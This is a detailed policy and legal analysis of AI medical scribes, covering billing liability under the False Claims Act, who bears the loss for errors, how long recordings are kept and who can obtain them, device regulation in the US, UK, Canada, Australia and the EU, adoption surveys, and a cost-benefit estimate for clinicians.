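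The federal False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for whether the claim is true, so the government doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to cheat. A doctor who misses one exaggerated sentence has probably just made a mistake. A doctor who signs hundreds of notes unread is at much greater risk of liability, and so is a hospital that sees its billing levels jump and doesn't ask why.

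For each false claim, the government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty, which in recent years has been at least about $14,000. If a hospital overcharged Medicare by $40 on each of 1,000 visits, the loss would be $40,000, triple damages would be $120,000, and the penalties could add $14 million. Most cases settle for far less, but the penalties give the government a lot of bargaining power.

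Billing cases may be easier to bring than malpractice cases because they don't require an injured patient. An employee who notices improper billing can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. The evidence may also be in the hospital's own data. UTHealth Houston warns that auditors can look for notes with identical structures, very fast sign-off, and billing levels that don't match how sick the patients are.

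Vendors try to pass this risk to customers as well. ClinicallyAI's terms require a licensed professional to approve AI output before "submission to any payer." But a private contract can't prevent the government from suing a vendor, and the False Claims Act also covers companies that cause others to submit false claims. In 2017, the EHR vendor eClinicalWorks agreed to pay $155 million to settle allegations that it had misled the government about its software and so caused its customers to make false claims for federal EHR subsidies. A vendor could face a similar case if it designed its AI scribe to exaggerate complexity, but it would be much harder to sue if its software just made mistakes sometimes.

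Aslim and colleagues and the UCSF researchers found increases in billing, but these are not evidence of fraud. To tell accurate coding from exaggeration, researchers would have to compare the bills with recordings of the visits.

Insurers generally can't tell from a claim that an AI scribe drafted the note. UTHealth Houston calls the software essentially "invisible to the payers," who care only whether the record reflects what happened. UCSF saw no increase in denied claims, but insurers can also pay for a lower level of service than the hospital billed, demand money back after an audit, or offer lower rates in the next contract. Lower rates would hurt every practice, including those that never exaggerated or don't use AI.

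### Who should bear the loss?

The main argument for holding clinicians responsible is that they are often best placed to prevent the harm. A family doctor who heard the patient mention warfarin, for example, knows why it matters and can fix the draft in seconds, while the vendor's staff weren't in the room. Holding clinicians responsible also requires no new law, so a hospital can buy an AI scribe knowing that existing rules on signatures, malpractice and insurance apply to the notes, as they did when transcriptionists typed them.

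Doctors are using AI scribes on these terms. About 70% of UCSF's physicians use one, according to Shryock, and Robert Wachter said the hospital might lose "a fair number of doctors" if it turned the software off. UCSF is only one well-funded academic center, but its experience suggests that fear of liability doesn't keep most doctors away.

The argument is weaker if doctors can't reliably catch the errors. Wachter doubts that anyone who has just seen 49 perfect notes will read the 50th attentively. Holding doctors liable gives them a reason to check notes more carefully, but not more time or a better memory. The hospital controls how many patients they see, and the vendor controls whether the software flags doubtful passages.

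Vendors can also fix some errors with far less effort than doctors need to catch them. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 clinician customers who each write 4,400 notes a year. If they spend ten extra seconds per note checking for one common error, they spend about 122,000 hours a year in total. The vendor could save most of that time by fixing the error once, but under the standard contracts it would pay little in damages if it didn't.

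Competition could make up for this if buyers could see which products make fewer mistakes. But Abridge's terms forbid users to publish test results or comparisons without its written consent, and Nuance's agreement forbids customers to release benchmark results. Both clauses make it harder for an accurate vendor to win customers from a careless one. Vendors still have a reason to fix mistakes, because they want to keep their customers and a doctor who keeps finding the same mistake will complain.

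A better division would make doctors liable for errors that a careful reader would notice, and vendors liable for errors that a careful reader would probably miss and that the vendor could reasonably have prevented. Under that rule, a vendor might have to pay for at least part of the warfarin patient's injury, because a missing drug is hard to spot hours after the visit. But disputes would be expensive, because the two sides would need the original draft, perhaps the recording, and experts to argue about what a careful reader would have noticed.

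In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when AI they used as intended injures a patient, Bettelheim reports. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the association wants that organization to share responsibility for the harm. The association represents doctors, so it has an interest in the outcome. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring AI.

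Compulsory insurance would help patients and hospitals recover money from small vendors, provided the policies covered fabrications and omissions. Disclosure would give buyers some of the information that the contracts now restrict. The shield might protect doctors who use AI scribes less than they expect. Vendors' terms define proper use to include checking the draft, so a doctor who signed the warfarin note without reading it would not have used the software as intended.

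## Is the recording kept, and who can demand it?

Most health systems seem to delete the recording within weeks or months, and patients usually can't get a copy before then. If the warfarin patient sued a year after her visit, she would probably find only the signed note, which wouldn't show whether she had mentioned the drug. A recording could settle that question, which is why malpractice insurers and hospital lawyers worry about keeping one.

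### What exists after a visit

The Star's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026, reprinted from The New York Times) reports that each health system and vendor sets its own rules for storing recordings. UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot* gives a storage limit of 90 days for both and 180 days for dictation, which the software uses to adapt to each clinician's voice.

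| Record | What it could show later | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | What people in the room said | 14 days at UCLA Health, up to 90 days with Dragon Copilot |
| Transcript | How the software turned the speech into text | The same |
| Draft | What the software wrote | Up to 90 days with Dragon Copilot |
| Edit history | What the clinician changed, and when | Depends on the EHR and the vendor |
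| Signed note | What the clinician vouched for | At least five years in hospitals under federal rules, longer in some states |

The person who signs a note can't always access the stored recording. According to Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs*, nurses can't play a recording back and can see the transcript only while they are working on the documentation.

The vendor may also have a fuller history of the note than the clinician does. Microsoft collects the audio, the clinician's edits and the signed note. It anonymizes some of this material within 90 days and trains its models only on the anonymized data. If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital can ask Microsoft to delete any data that still identifies them, but Microsoft will keep data it has already anonymized.

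AI scribes can also produce technical records. Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News* mentions prompts and confidence scores and notes that health systems must decide which of these belong in the legal medical record. A patient's lawyer would be interested in a low confidence score on a drug name, especially if the doctor never saw it.

### Why insurers prefer deletion

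In a December 2025 *New England Journal of Medicine* article on visit transcripts, Goodman and Morgan describe a hypothetical patient whose back hurts to touch, with pain that feels "like fire across the side" and doesn't get worse with movement. The AI draft reduces this to musculoskeletal back pain and recommends physical therapy. The missing details could point to shingles without a rash, according to *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a summary of the article on IPCSG's blog for prostate cancer patients. If the patient sued over a missed diagnosis, the transcript would show that the doctor had heard those details.

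The malpractice insurer ProAssurance expects courts to let patients' lawyers obtain any complete recording that a practice keeps. Its *Always On* warns that even a minor mismatch between the audio and the note could cast doubt on the whole record and suggest that the doctor didn't check the draft. The insurer sees "scant justification" for keeping audio once an accurate note is in the EHR. But the practice may not know whether the note is accurate, and the audio is the best way to find out.

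A recording can also clear a doctor. If a patient claims that nobody mentioned a drug's side effects, the audio may prove otherwise. Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues argue in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (2026) that a transcript showing sound reasoning can be valuable in litigation, though it won't help in every dispute. McDermott adds that some institutions may want recordings as evidence of patients' aggressive behavior.

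Hospitals have to set a retention policy before they know which recordings will help them. A doctor who gives a warning can also write it in the note, so the defense often has other evidence. A patient who mentioned a symptom that the note omits may have only the recording. Patients therefore probably lose more evidence than doctors do when a hospital deletes recordings.

Patients also have reasons to want recordings deleted. Recordings capture asides that a doctor would have left out of the note, and details about relatives and friends who never agreed to be recorded, as *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out. AAOS, an association of orthopedic surgeons, warns that such details could still turn up in a chart summary requested by the billing department. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, however, objects that deletion erases patients' accounts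 in their own words.

| Retention choice | Patient | Clinician | Hospital | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at sign-off | Most privacy, but no proof of what was said | No audio to contradict the note or support it | Little to protect or hand over, but no way to check accuracy later | Loses the data unless it has already made an anonymized copy |
| Keep for 14 to 90 days | Some time to dispute an error | Can check a doubtful passage if the software allows it | Can test notes for errors, but must be ready to stop deletion | Has time to investigate faults and anonymize data |
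| Keep for years | Strongest evidence, greatest exposure to a leak | Any visit could come under scrutiny | Useful for research, but also for plaintiffs and hackers | More data to secure, including evidence of its own errors |
| Keep only a de-identified copy | Less exposure, but little help in a dispute | Hard for anyone to link to a particular visit | Can study errors at lower legal risk | Can train models if the contract allows it |

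Misrai and colleagues propose a compromise in which the hospital keeps the audio briefly under strict access controls, then deletes it. It would keep transcripts with patients' identities disguised, and reviewers independent of the clinicians' managers would use them to check the quality of care. Nobody has yet tested the full proposal, and clinicians might talk differently if they expected an audit.

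### The Washington ruling

In March 2026, Gail Renee Raphael had a telehealth visit with a primary care doctor at The Vancouver Clinic in Washington State, according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* and the AMA. During the visit, they discussed the doctor's unsuccessful attempts to find Raphael a rheumatologist. At the end, the doctor said she was withdrawing as Raphael's physician. The clinic's AI scribe, DAX, had recorded the conversation, and Raphael went to court to get the audio.

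Washington law gives patients the right to see and copy their recorded healthcare information within 15 working days of a written request. A provider can refuse if it reasonably concludes that the information was compiled and is used solely for litigation, quality assurance, peer review or administrative purposes. The clinic argued that the recording was administrative.

On August 7, the Clark County Superior Court agreed with the clinic in *Raphael v. Mantei* that Raphael had no right to the audio. The court read "administrative purpose" in its ordinary sense, as the internal operation or use of an institution. It found that the exception applied because the clinic used recordings to help doctors with the time-consuming work of writing up visits.

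The American Medical Association and Washington's medical and hospital associations had filed a brief supporting this result. They compared the recording to dictation or a doctor's handwritten notes, which are temporary aids to writing the record. In their view, only the final note reflects the physician's professional judgment and is used in the patient's care.

The comparison with dictation is reasonable as to the recording's purpose, but dictation contains what the doctor chose to say about the patient, while the DAX audio contained Raphael's own words. The word "solely" could also cause trouble for other clinics. If a vendor uses recordings to improve its product, a patient could argue that they no longer serve only the clinic's administration.

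A trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts, so another judge in Washington could decide the same question differently. There was no known appeal as of early December 2026. If Raphael did appeal, a published appellate decision would carry much more weight.

The ruling also leaves open whether a patient could obtain a recording in a malpractice case. The associations wanted protection from litigation discovery too, but Raphael relied on a law about access to medical records. In discovery, a patient's lawyer can generally request relevant material even if it isn't part of the medical record. If the audio still exists, a patient with no right to a copy after the visit might get one by suing for malpractice.

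### The federal right to see records

HIPAA gives patients a separate right to their information in a "designated record set," which includes medical and billing records and any other records used to make decisions about the patient. McDermott explains that this right doesn't cover drafts but may cover a recording or transcript, depending on when and how clinicians use it.

If a doctor signs the note on the day of the visit and never reopens the transcript, the hospital can plausibly say that the transcript was only a step in producing the note. But if the doctor leaves the note unfinished and consults the transcript a week later to choose a treatment, the transcript has helped decide the patient's care. McDermott warns that transcripts may tempt busy clinicians to put off their notes, which would make this more likely. A written policy that excludes transcripts from the record would be less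 convincing if doctors routinely used them to treat patients.

The Washington court applied state law, so its ruling doesn't settle what HIPAA requires. Patients can't sue under HIPAA, but they can complain to HHS if a provider wrongly refuses access. Providers normally have 30 days to answer a request, but UCLA keeps its recordings for only 14. A patient who wants the audio would have to ask quickly, and the hospital would have to suspend deletion while it considered the request.

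Patients can avoid this problem by asking to record the visit themselves, which The Star reports is already common in some specialties, such as oncology. According to IPCSG, Goodman and Morgan argue that this is a reason not to delete transcripts, because a hospital without one will have no record besides the patient's to help resolve a dispute.

### When deletion has to stop

A hospital can generally delete recordings under a routine policy until it reasonably expects a lawsuit. From then on, it must preserve relevant evidence, including data a vendor stores for it. Its lawyers usually issue a "litigation hold," an instruction to stop deleting anything connected with the case. A letter from a patient's lawyer would clearly trigger this duty, and a complaint about a serious injury might.

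In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when electronic evidence is lost because a party didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the evidence can't be replaced. The judge can order measures to make up for any harm to the other side's case. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell jurors to presume the evidence was unfavorable to that party, or decide the case against it. State courts, which hear most malpractice cases, have their own rules.

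In the warfarin example, the urgent care clinician prescribed the antibiotic 21 days after the family doctor's visit. Suppose the patient started bleeding on day 25 and her lawyer wrote to the family doctor's employer on day 60. Under a 14-day policy, the audio would have been gone before the bleeding started. Under a 30-day policy, it would have been deleted while she was in the hospital, probably before the employer knew that its note was involved. Only a 90-day policy would have left a recording to preserve when the letter arrived.

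A short retention period lets a hospital avoid most preservation disputes, as long as it applies the same period to every patient. Deleting one patient's recording early because she had complained would look like destroying evidence. The hospital also needs to know which AI scribes its doctors use. Paul Lukac, UCLA Health's chief AI officer, told The Star that a vendor is bound only by its own terms if a doctor uses its product without a formal contract. The hospital might then have no practical way to find or save the audio.

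Deletion doesn't remove all the evidence of a careless review, because the EHR might still show how quickly the doctor signed the note.

### Has fear of disclosure slowed adoption?

Fear of disclosure seems to have led institutions to keep recordings for less time more than it has slowed adoption. According to IPCSG, Goodman and Morgan believe that most, and perhaps all, American institutions delete transcripts after clinicians finalize their notes, mainly because of malpractice risk. They base this on conversations with colleagues and discussions in research and legal networks, because hospitals haven't published their policies. Privacy is another reason to delete recordings, so it is hard to tell how much of the practice comes from fear of lawsuits.

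Fear of disclosure seems to have affected EHRs differently from AI scribes, since Miller and Tucker found that electronic discovery rules slowed EHR adoption. A hospital has to keep the medical record, but it can use an AI scribe and delete the audio, as UCLA does. No hospital is known to have refused to buy an AI scribe because lawyers might obtain the recordings, although a small practice that decided against one for this reason would probably not announce it.

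Some clinicians interviewed at one site for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* named medical-legal consequences as a barrier to using the software. One worried about how a slightly wrong note and an impersonal visit would look to a patient "when it's time to file a lawsuit." Deleting the recording wouldn't remove that fear, because it concerns the signed note. Another thought clinicians and lawyers were more concerned about the issue than patients were.

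A court order forcing a hospital to hand over a damaging recording would be a better test of whether disclosure deters buyers. Hospitals could respond by keeping recordings for 14 days instead of 90, or by not keeping them at all, which would be much easier than taking the software away from doctors who like it.

Faster deletion would make it even harder to learn how many errors doctors miss when they sign AI-drafted notes. Goodman and Morgan suggest permanently de-identifying transcripts, or passing laws to shield them from discovery for a time. They also note that existing law may protect transcripts used only for quality improvement. If its lawyers were satisfied with that protection, a hospital could compare a random sample of recordings with the signed notes during the 14 days before deletion, and keep only the error counts.

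## Does approval in advance slow adoption more than lawsuits afterwards?

American hospitals can buy an AI scribe without a regulator's approval and deal with any lawsuits later. England made buyers and vendors meet more conditions first. Those conditions may have slowed adoption in English hospitals, but they did little to stop family doctors, many of whom chose an AI scribe themselves. Among family doctors who stopped using one, more cited liability than an official request to stop. Comparing countries can't show whether approval or lawsuits slow adoption more, because the countries' funding and record software differ as much as their rules.

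### What American device law leaves out

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 narrowed the definition of a device to exclude software that gives a healthcare facility administrative support, such as billing or scheduling. It also excludes software that serves as an electronic version of a paper chart, as long as it doesn't interpret the record for diagnosis or treatment. The act doesn't mention AI scribes, but a scribe that only drafts a note for a clinician to sign fits these exclusions fairly well.

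An AI scribe that suggests diagnoses might not be exempt from FDA regulation. Decision-support software is exempt only if it serves health professionals and lets them check the basis of each recommendation for themselves. A scribe that suggested pneumonia and pointed to the fever and cough the patient had described might still be exempt. One that suggested pneumonia without giving reasons, or based the suggestion on the sound of the cough, probably wouldn't be. A vendor could therefore turn an exempt product into a medical device with a software update, without the hospital noticing.

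Both the United States and England set requirements in advance and let patients sue afterwards. The US law HIPAA, for example, requires a contract before a vendor handles patient information. The two countries differ mainly in how much a buyer or vendor has to show before anyone uses the product.

### England's Class I rule

NHS England, which oversees England's public health service, issued national guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. Sinclair McAusland explains in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare* that an AI scribe counted as a medical device if it produced summaries for a medical purpose.

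In June 2025, Alec Price-Forbes of NHS England wrote to technology leaders about vendors that didn't meet its standards. Any AI scribe that wrote summaries needed at least Class I medical device status. Class I is the lowest risk level, and vendors certify themselves (Mind the Product, *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools*). NHS England also warned that the local hospital trust, practice or clinician would be liable for a non-compliant product (Patient Safety Learning, *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects*, 2025).

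Buyers also had to complete paperwork. Surrey and Sussex LMCs, committees that represent local general practitioners, told practices that each deployment needed a trained clinical safety officer, a written safety case and a data protection assessment. The committees thought it unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own officer. The most advanced training cost £475, and places were limited. *Artificial Intelligence Scribes in Primary Care* (Milbank Memorial Fund, 2025) also describes the requirements as a barrier for small practices, which provide most British primary care.

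Getting approval in advance takes about the same amount of work however many doctors benefit. If the paperwork took 60 hours, a practice with five doctors would spend 12 hours per doctor, while a hospital with 1,000 would spend less than four minutes. The hospital's assessment would probably take longer, but not 200 times longer. The risk of a lawsuit, by contrast, grows with the number of visits a doctor records.

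Few vendors were ready for the rule. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a review of products marketed in November 2025, identified 118 AI scribes. Only nine claimed Class I status, and the researchers could confirm only six of those on the official register. Some of the other vendors may have registered without advertising it.

NHS England then set up a national registry of suppliers in a market that some had called the "Wild West," according to Patient Safety Learning. NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (October 2025) made Class I status a condition of entry. The registry opened on January 16, 2026, with 19 suppliers, according to NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026). That was about a fifth of the firms thought to be supplying the health service.

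A product could have Class I status and appear on the registry without an independent body having tested it. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* explains that officials check only whether a supplier has submitted the required evidence, and that they don't endorse any supplier. Hospitals and practices have to judge the evidence themselves. England is therefore a test of how conditions set before use affect adoption, but a poor test of the kind of approval a new drug needs.

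### Britain changes course

On July 29, 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) took ordinary AI scribes out of device regulation. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives nine examples, including these:

| What the AI scribe does | Medical device in Great Britain? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarizes a visit for the clinician to review | No |
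| Suggests codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Drafts a discharge letter from the visit and the patient's record | No |
| Offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses | Yes |
| Only summarizes, but the vendor advertises that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Saves the note and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |

The advertising example shows that two scribes with identical software can have different legal status if a sentence on one vendor's website states a medical purpose. A disclaimer doesn't change that status if the vendor makes medical claims elsewhere. The MHRA puts products that give decisive information for a diagnosis in Class IIa, so a vendor needs certification from an outside body before selling such a scribe.

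Britain and the United States now treat basic AI scribes much the same. Britain seems stricter about suggested diagnoses, since an American vendor may avoid regulation by showing the reasons for them.

In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for hospital doctors, objected to the change. It argues that AI scribes are "inference machines" because they decide what is important enough to include. It expects more of the responsibility for errors to fall on clinicians and trusts, and warns that failures could lead to harsher rules later. The technology industry body techUK welcomed the clarity of the change in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026).

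The college is right that summarizing involves judgment, but self-certification was unlikely to catch many omissions. If scribes are not classed as medical devices, the more important loss may be information about serious incidents, which device makers must report to the MHRA. Vendors of these scribes must still meet a separate NHS safety standard.

NHS England kept its registry and its other conditions. In a joint letter with the MHRA, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), it told hospital boards to train staff, monitor risks and make sure that users review every output before relying on it. By October 8, the *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers. It is unclear how many of the 11 new suppliers joined because of the July decision, since applications had reopened in February.

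Responsibility for a wrong note is also broadly similar in the two countries. According to NHS England, a trust or practice owes its patients a duty of care that it can't hand over to a vendor. It may have to pay for an error first and then try to recover the money from the vendor. But state-backed schemes cover most negligence claims against English trusts and GPs, so an individual English doctor usually has less money at stake than an American one.

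### GPs who didn't wait

*Ambient AI in primary care* found that 14% of British GPs surveyed in August 2025 used AI scribes. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 598 GPs between September 11 and October 7, 2025, and found that 40% used them and another 23% had done so in the past. Use can't have nearly tripled in a few weeks. Neither survey drew a random sample, and the later one recruited GPs through a market research company and had too many young men. Weighting the answers to match the workforce raised the 40% figure to 43%, but it couldn't correct for GPs who joined the panel because they like technology.

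Even by the lower figure, thousands of GPs were using AI scribes when few vendors claimed to meet the device rule. Most users in Derksen and colleagues' survey had acted on a colleague's recommendation. Only 26% of current users said their practice had commissioned the product, and 13% said a local health body had, so at least about 60% named neither.

A practice that chose its scribe informally didn't necessarily use an unapproved one. The two most popular products, Heidi Health and Accurx Scribe, both later appeared on the NHS registry. But a practice could use a compliant product without doing its own safety case, and the survey didn't cover whether practices had done one. Price-Forbes had complained that non-compliant products were widely used as free trials, although NHS England limits pilots to four months and doesn't exempt them from its rules.

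Employers often seem to have neither encouraged nor prohibited the use of generative AI. Among 249 British GPs who used it for clinical tasks, 85% said their employer hadn't encouraged it and only 3% said their employer had prohibited it, according to *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence*. Official counts of purchases would miss most of this use and wouldn't show how doctors use the software. In the August survey, 37% of users didn't routinely ask for patients' consent, and 9% of the current users who described their use to Derksen and colleagues said it included help with clinical decisions.

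### Why GPs stopped

The most direct comparison of advance approval and later lawsuits as deterrents comes from the 136 former users in Derksen and colleagues' survey, who could give more than one reason for stopping.

| Reason for giving up an AI scribe | Share of former users |
|---|---|
| Lack of support from the practice | 32% |
| Medicolegal and liability issues | 28% |
| The product was no longer available | 18% |
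| High costs | 15% |
| An official request to stop | 9% |

About 10% of people who had ever used an AI scribe had stopped at least partly because of liability, and 3% because of an official request.

These answers probably understate the effect of the rules. NHS England's letter told clinicians they would be liable for non-compliant products, so some GPs who cited liability may have been reacting to the letter, and some practices may have withdrawn their support because of it. But former users had stopped about six and a half months before the survey on average, so some had stopped before the letter was sent. Only 6% of former users said they didn't intend to use an AI scribe again.

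Private practice provides some evidence that the conditions did slow adoption. In the same survey, 78% of GPs who regularly did private work had used an AI scribe, compared with 55% of those who did none. NHS purchasing rules matter less in private practice. But private doctors may also have more money for software and more freedom to choose it, so the 23-point gap is best treated as the most those rules could explain.

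Uncertainty about blame may deter GPs who have never tried an AI scribe. Nuffield Trust's *AI*, based on research with GPs, predicts that many will avoid AI tools in clinical practice until they know who is at fault when something goes wrong. This concern is about lawsuits and professional discipline, but a regulator could ease it by setting clear rules in advance.

### Canada's free licenses and Australia's rules

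Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded organization, offered primary care clinicians a free 12-month license for an AI scribe, and more than 10,000 registered within two weeks, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *AI Scribes Demonstrate Healthcare AI's Potential, but Fragmentation Risks Canada's Commercialization Opportunity*. The demand suggests that cost had been holding many of them back, though registering for free software takes little commitment. The number who pay to continue after the license expires will be better evidence. The College of Family Physicians of Canada (2026) wants the federal government to cover the cost permanently, at about $100 million a year, and to shift responsibility for data security from doctors to vendors.

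Ontario also approved vendors in advance, but healthcare providers can still buy products that aren't on its list. The approval process did little to exclude weak products. Vendors needed 371 of 530 points overall, and the scored round set no minimum for any single criterion. A vendor could therefore score zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still pass. The Auditor General of Ontario found that 11 of the 20 approved vendors hadn't supplied an outside security audit or certification.

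The accuracy test was also easy to game because vendors ran the two simulated visits through their own software and submitted the notes without a live demonstration. They could have tried several times and sent in the best result. Even so, six of the 20 products missed important mental health details in both visits. The auditor cited England's Class I rule as a better approach, but Britain abandoned that rule about two months later.

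In September 2024, before Ontario had its list of approved vendors, an AI transcription tool recorded a meeting about patients at one of its hospitals and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. A former employee had used the tool, which the hospital had never approved. The list wouldn't have prevented this unless the hospital had also blocked other software.

Australia's rules resemble Britain's new ones. Its device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, doesn't regulate AI scribes that only transcribe, but does regulate those that propose a diagnosis or treatment the clinician didn't mention. The agency that registers health professionals tells them to check their notes and to get consent, partly because recording a private conversation without consent can be a crime in some states. Australia has no known official accuracy test like Ontario's.

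### The European Union adds a stronger right to sue

A hospital in the European Union must meet data protection requirements before it records anyone. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, it needs a legal ground for using health information, such as providing care, and a written contract with the vendor, similar to a business associate agreement. It usually also has to assess the privacy risks in advance. National law may add a consent requirement, as in Germany, where secretly recording a private conversation is a crime.

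In the EU, too, whether software counts as a device depends on its intended purpose, but the rules for devices are stricter than Britain's. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa or higher, so an outside body has to certify it. A scribe that only transcribes is unlikely to be a device, while one that summarizes is harder to classify. The AI Act adds duties on risk management and human oversight for AI in devices that need outside certification. Makers of these devices originally had until August 2027 to comply, and amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 move the deadline to August 2028. Most of these duties wouldn't apply to an ordinary scribe.

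The new Product Liability Directive strengthens the position of injured patients. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. It explicitly treats software as a product, while American courts still disagree about whether software is one. A patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the vendor was careless.

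The directive would help the warfarin patient, whose doctor signed a note that left out her blood thinner. A court could presume that the software was defective if a defect was likely but the software was too complex for her to prove it. The vendor couldn't use its contract with the hospital to limit what it owed her. It also couldn't pay her less because the doctor had been careless too, although it might be able to recover some of the money from the doctor. She would still have to persuade the court that the scribe was defective because it omitted something, even though its vendor warns of omissions.

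Europe will therefore set stricter conditions before AI tools can be used and give people stronger legal claims if the tools cause harm. Vendors might raise prices to cover the risk, or hospitals might buy more readily because someone else could share the cost of an error. No court has applied the new rules yet, so there is no evidence for either effect.

### Which countries are ahead?

The closest thing to a common measure of adoption is a 2025 survey of 10,895 primary care physicians in ten countries, described in the Commonwealth Fund's *Causes and Impacts of Burnout Among Primary Care Physicians in 10 Countries*. *How AI is Helping with Physician Paperwork* (Zhang, 2026) reports that 55% of those in New Zealand used some kind of AI, followed by 46% in Canada. The United States was also surveyed, so its share can't have been higher than Canada's, whereas one might expect American physicians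 to be far ahead if advance conditions were the main obstacle elsewhere. But the question covered all AI, and AI scribes may account for only part of the reported use.

Other figures measure different things:

| Place | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| United States, early 2026 | 28% | Physicians using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes |
| United Kingdom, August 2025 | 14% | GPs using AI scribes |
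| United Kingdom, September–October 2025 | 40% | GPs using AI scribes, in a different survey |
| Canada, August 2025 | 9.2% | Family doctors actively using AI scribes, apparently on the free licenses |
| Australia and the European Union | None known | No comparable national or EU-wide figure for AI scribes |

Zhang also reports that 68% of Canadian family doctors with access to an AI scribe used it often, compared with an average of 45% across the surveyed countries. These figures don't measure how many doctors had access.

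The gap is wider among hospitals. Concordance's *NHS Adoption · Coverage Map*, a private count based largely on public announcements, found AI documentation tools at 13 of England's 205 NHS trusts in March 2026. The same page lists 88% of trusts as having none, which would imply about 25 adopters, so the count isn't reliable. But either share is far below the nearly two-thirds reported for American hospitals using Epic nine months earlier.

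England's rules don't seem to explain that gap, because GPs did not lag even though the same device rule covered them and compliance was harder for a small practice. GPs may have avoided the lag because they can start using a free scribe on their own, while a hospital has to sign a contract and involve its lawyers. The rules may therefore have slowed official purchases much more than actual use.

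### Money and record software

American hospitals can earn more by seeing extra patients or billing at a higher level. Much of British GPs' income depends on how many patients they have registered, so an extra appointment brings in little. GPs in focus groups for Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* said they used the time AI saved mainly to rest and work less overtime. Those benefits are a good reason for a doctor to want an AI scribe, but a weaker reason for a health service to pay for one.

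Record software may matter even more. NHS England regards integration with the patient record as essential, so a hospital may have to wait for its record supplier before adopting a scribe. Oracle Health released its own AI scribe across the NHS only in February 2026, after pilots at three trusts (Horton, 2026, *Oracle rolls out clinical AI note-taking tool across NHS*). In Derksen and colleagues' survey, 55% of current users had an AI scribe built into their computer system, compared with 28% of former users. This suggests that doctors are more likely to keep a scribe that works with their records, although some former users had tried earlier products, when fewer were integrated.

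If adoption of AI scribes speeds up after Britain's change of course on July 29, 2026, it will be hard to tell whether the lighter rule was responsible, because NHS England used the same letter to announce national help with buying and introducing them, starting in outpatient clinics. Northern Ireland might offer a partial check, because EU device law still applies there, but it has its own health service and only 15 of the GPs in Derksen and colleagues' survey worked there.

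## What does this case predict for AI in other regulated sectors?

AI will probably spread quickly in regulated work where a licensed professional signs the result and gains from using the software, and more slowly where the software acts alone. Lawyers have taken up AI at least as fast as doctors, although courts punish them for citing cases it invented. In Utah, companies fairly easily got permission for AI to prescribe medication, but the first of these services received only 2,317 requests in nine months. Both examples fit the prediction but are too few to prove it.

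### When is an AI scribe worth buying?

A buyer should adopt an AI tool when:

benefit > license price + review time + compliance cost + expected liability

Expected liability is the chance of having to pay for a mistake multiplied by the likely payment.

The American clinician in this example works 220 days a year, sees 20 patients a day and records half of the visits. Rotenstein and colleagues put the extra revenue at $167 a month and the time saved at 16.0 minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled care, or about 4.9 hours a month for this clinician. Monthly fees can reach several hundred dollars per clinician, according to an editorial cited in Awesome Capital's *AI Scribes Boost Physician RVUs* (2026), and this example uses $300.

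There are no good published figures for compliance or liability costs per clinician, so the rest of this estimate relies on assumptions. It assumes that an hour of the clinician's time is worth $100 and that asking for consent takes 15 seconds. At the error rate from the Davis pilot, with 14.9% of serious errors missed, the clinician would sign off on about 17 serious errors a year. The estimate also assumes that one in 10,000 of those errors leads to a $500,000 payment.

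| Item | Per month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue | +$167 | Measured |
| Time saved | +$489 | Hours measured, value of an hour assumed |
| License | −$300 | Assumed, within the reported range |
| Asking for consent | −$76 | Assumed |
| Expected malpractice cost | −$72 | Error rate measured, the rest assumed |
| Net gain | +$208 | |

Review time has no separate row because the researchers measured all documentation time, including time clinicians spent editing drafts. The saving is therefore net of the checking that clinicians do now. The two benefits overlap slightly because extra visits use up some of the time saved.

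| Change to the example | Net gain per month |
|---|---|
| Extra revenue of $87, the low end of the margin of error | +$128 |
| Extra revenue of $254, the UCSF estimate | +$295 |
| The clinician's time counts for nothing | −$205 |
| The license costs $600 | −$92 |
| The clinician spends one more minute checking each AI draft | −$98 |
| The expected malpractice cost is four times as high | −$8 |
| A solo practice spends 60 hours on paperwork in the first year | −$292 |

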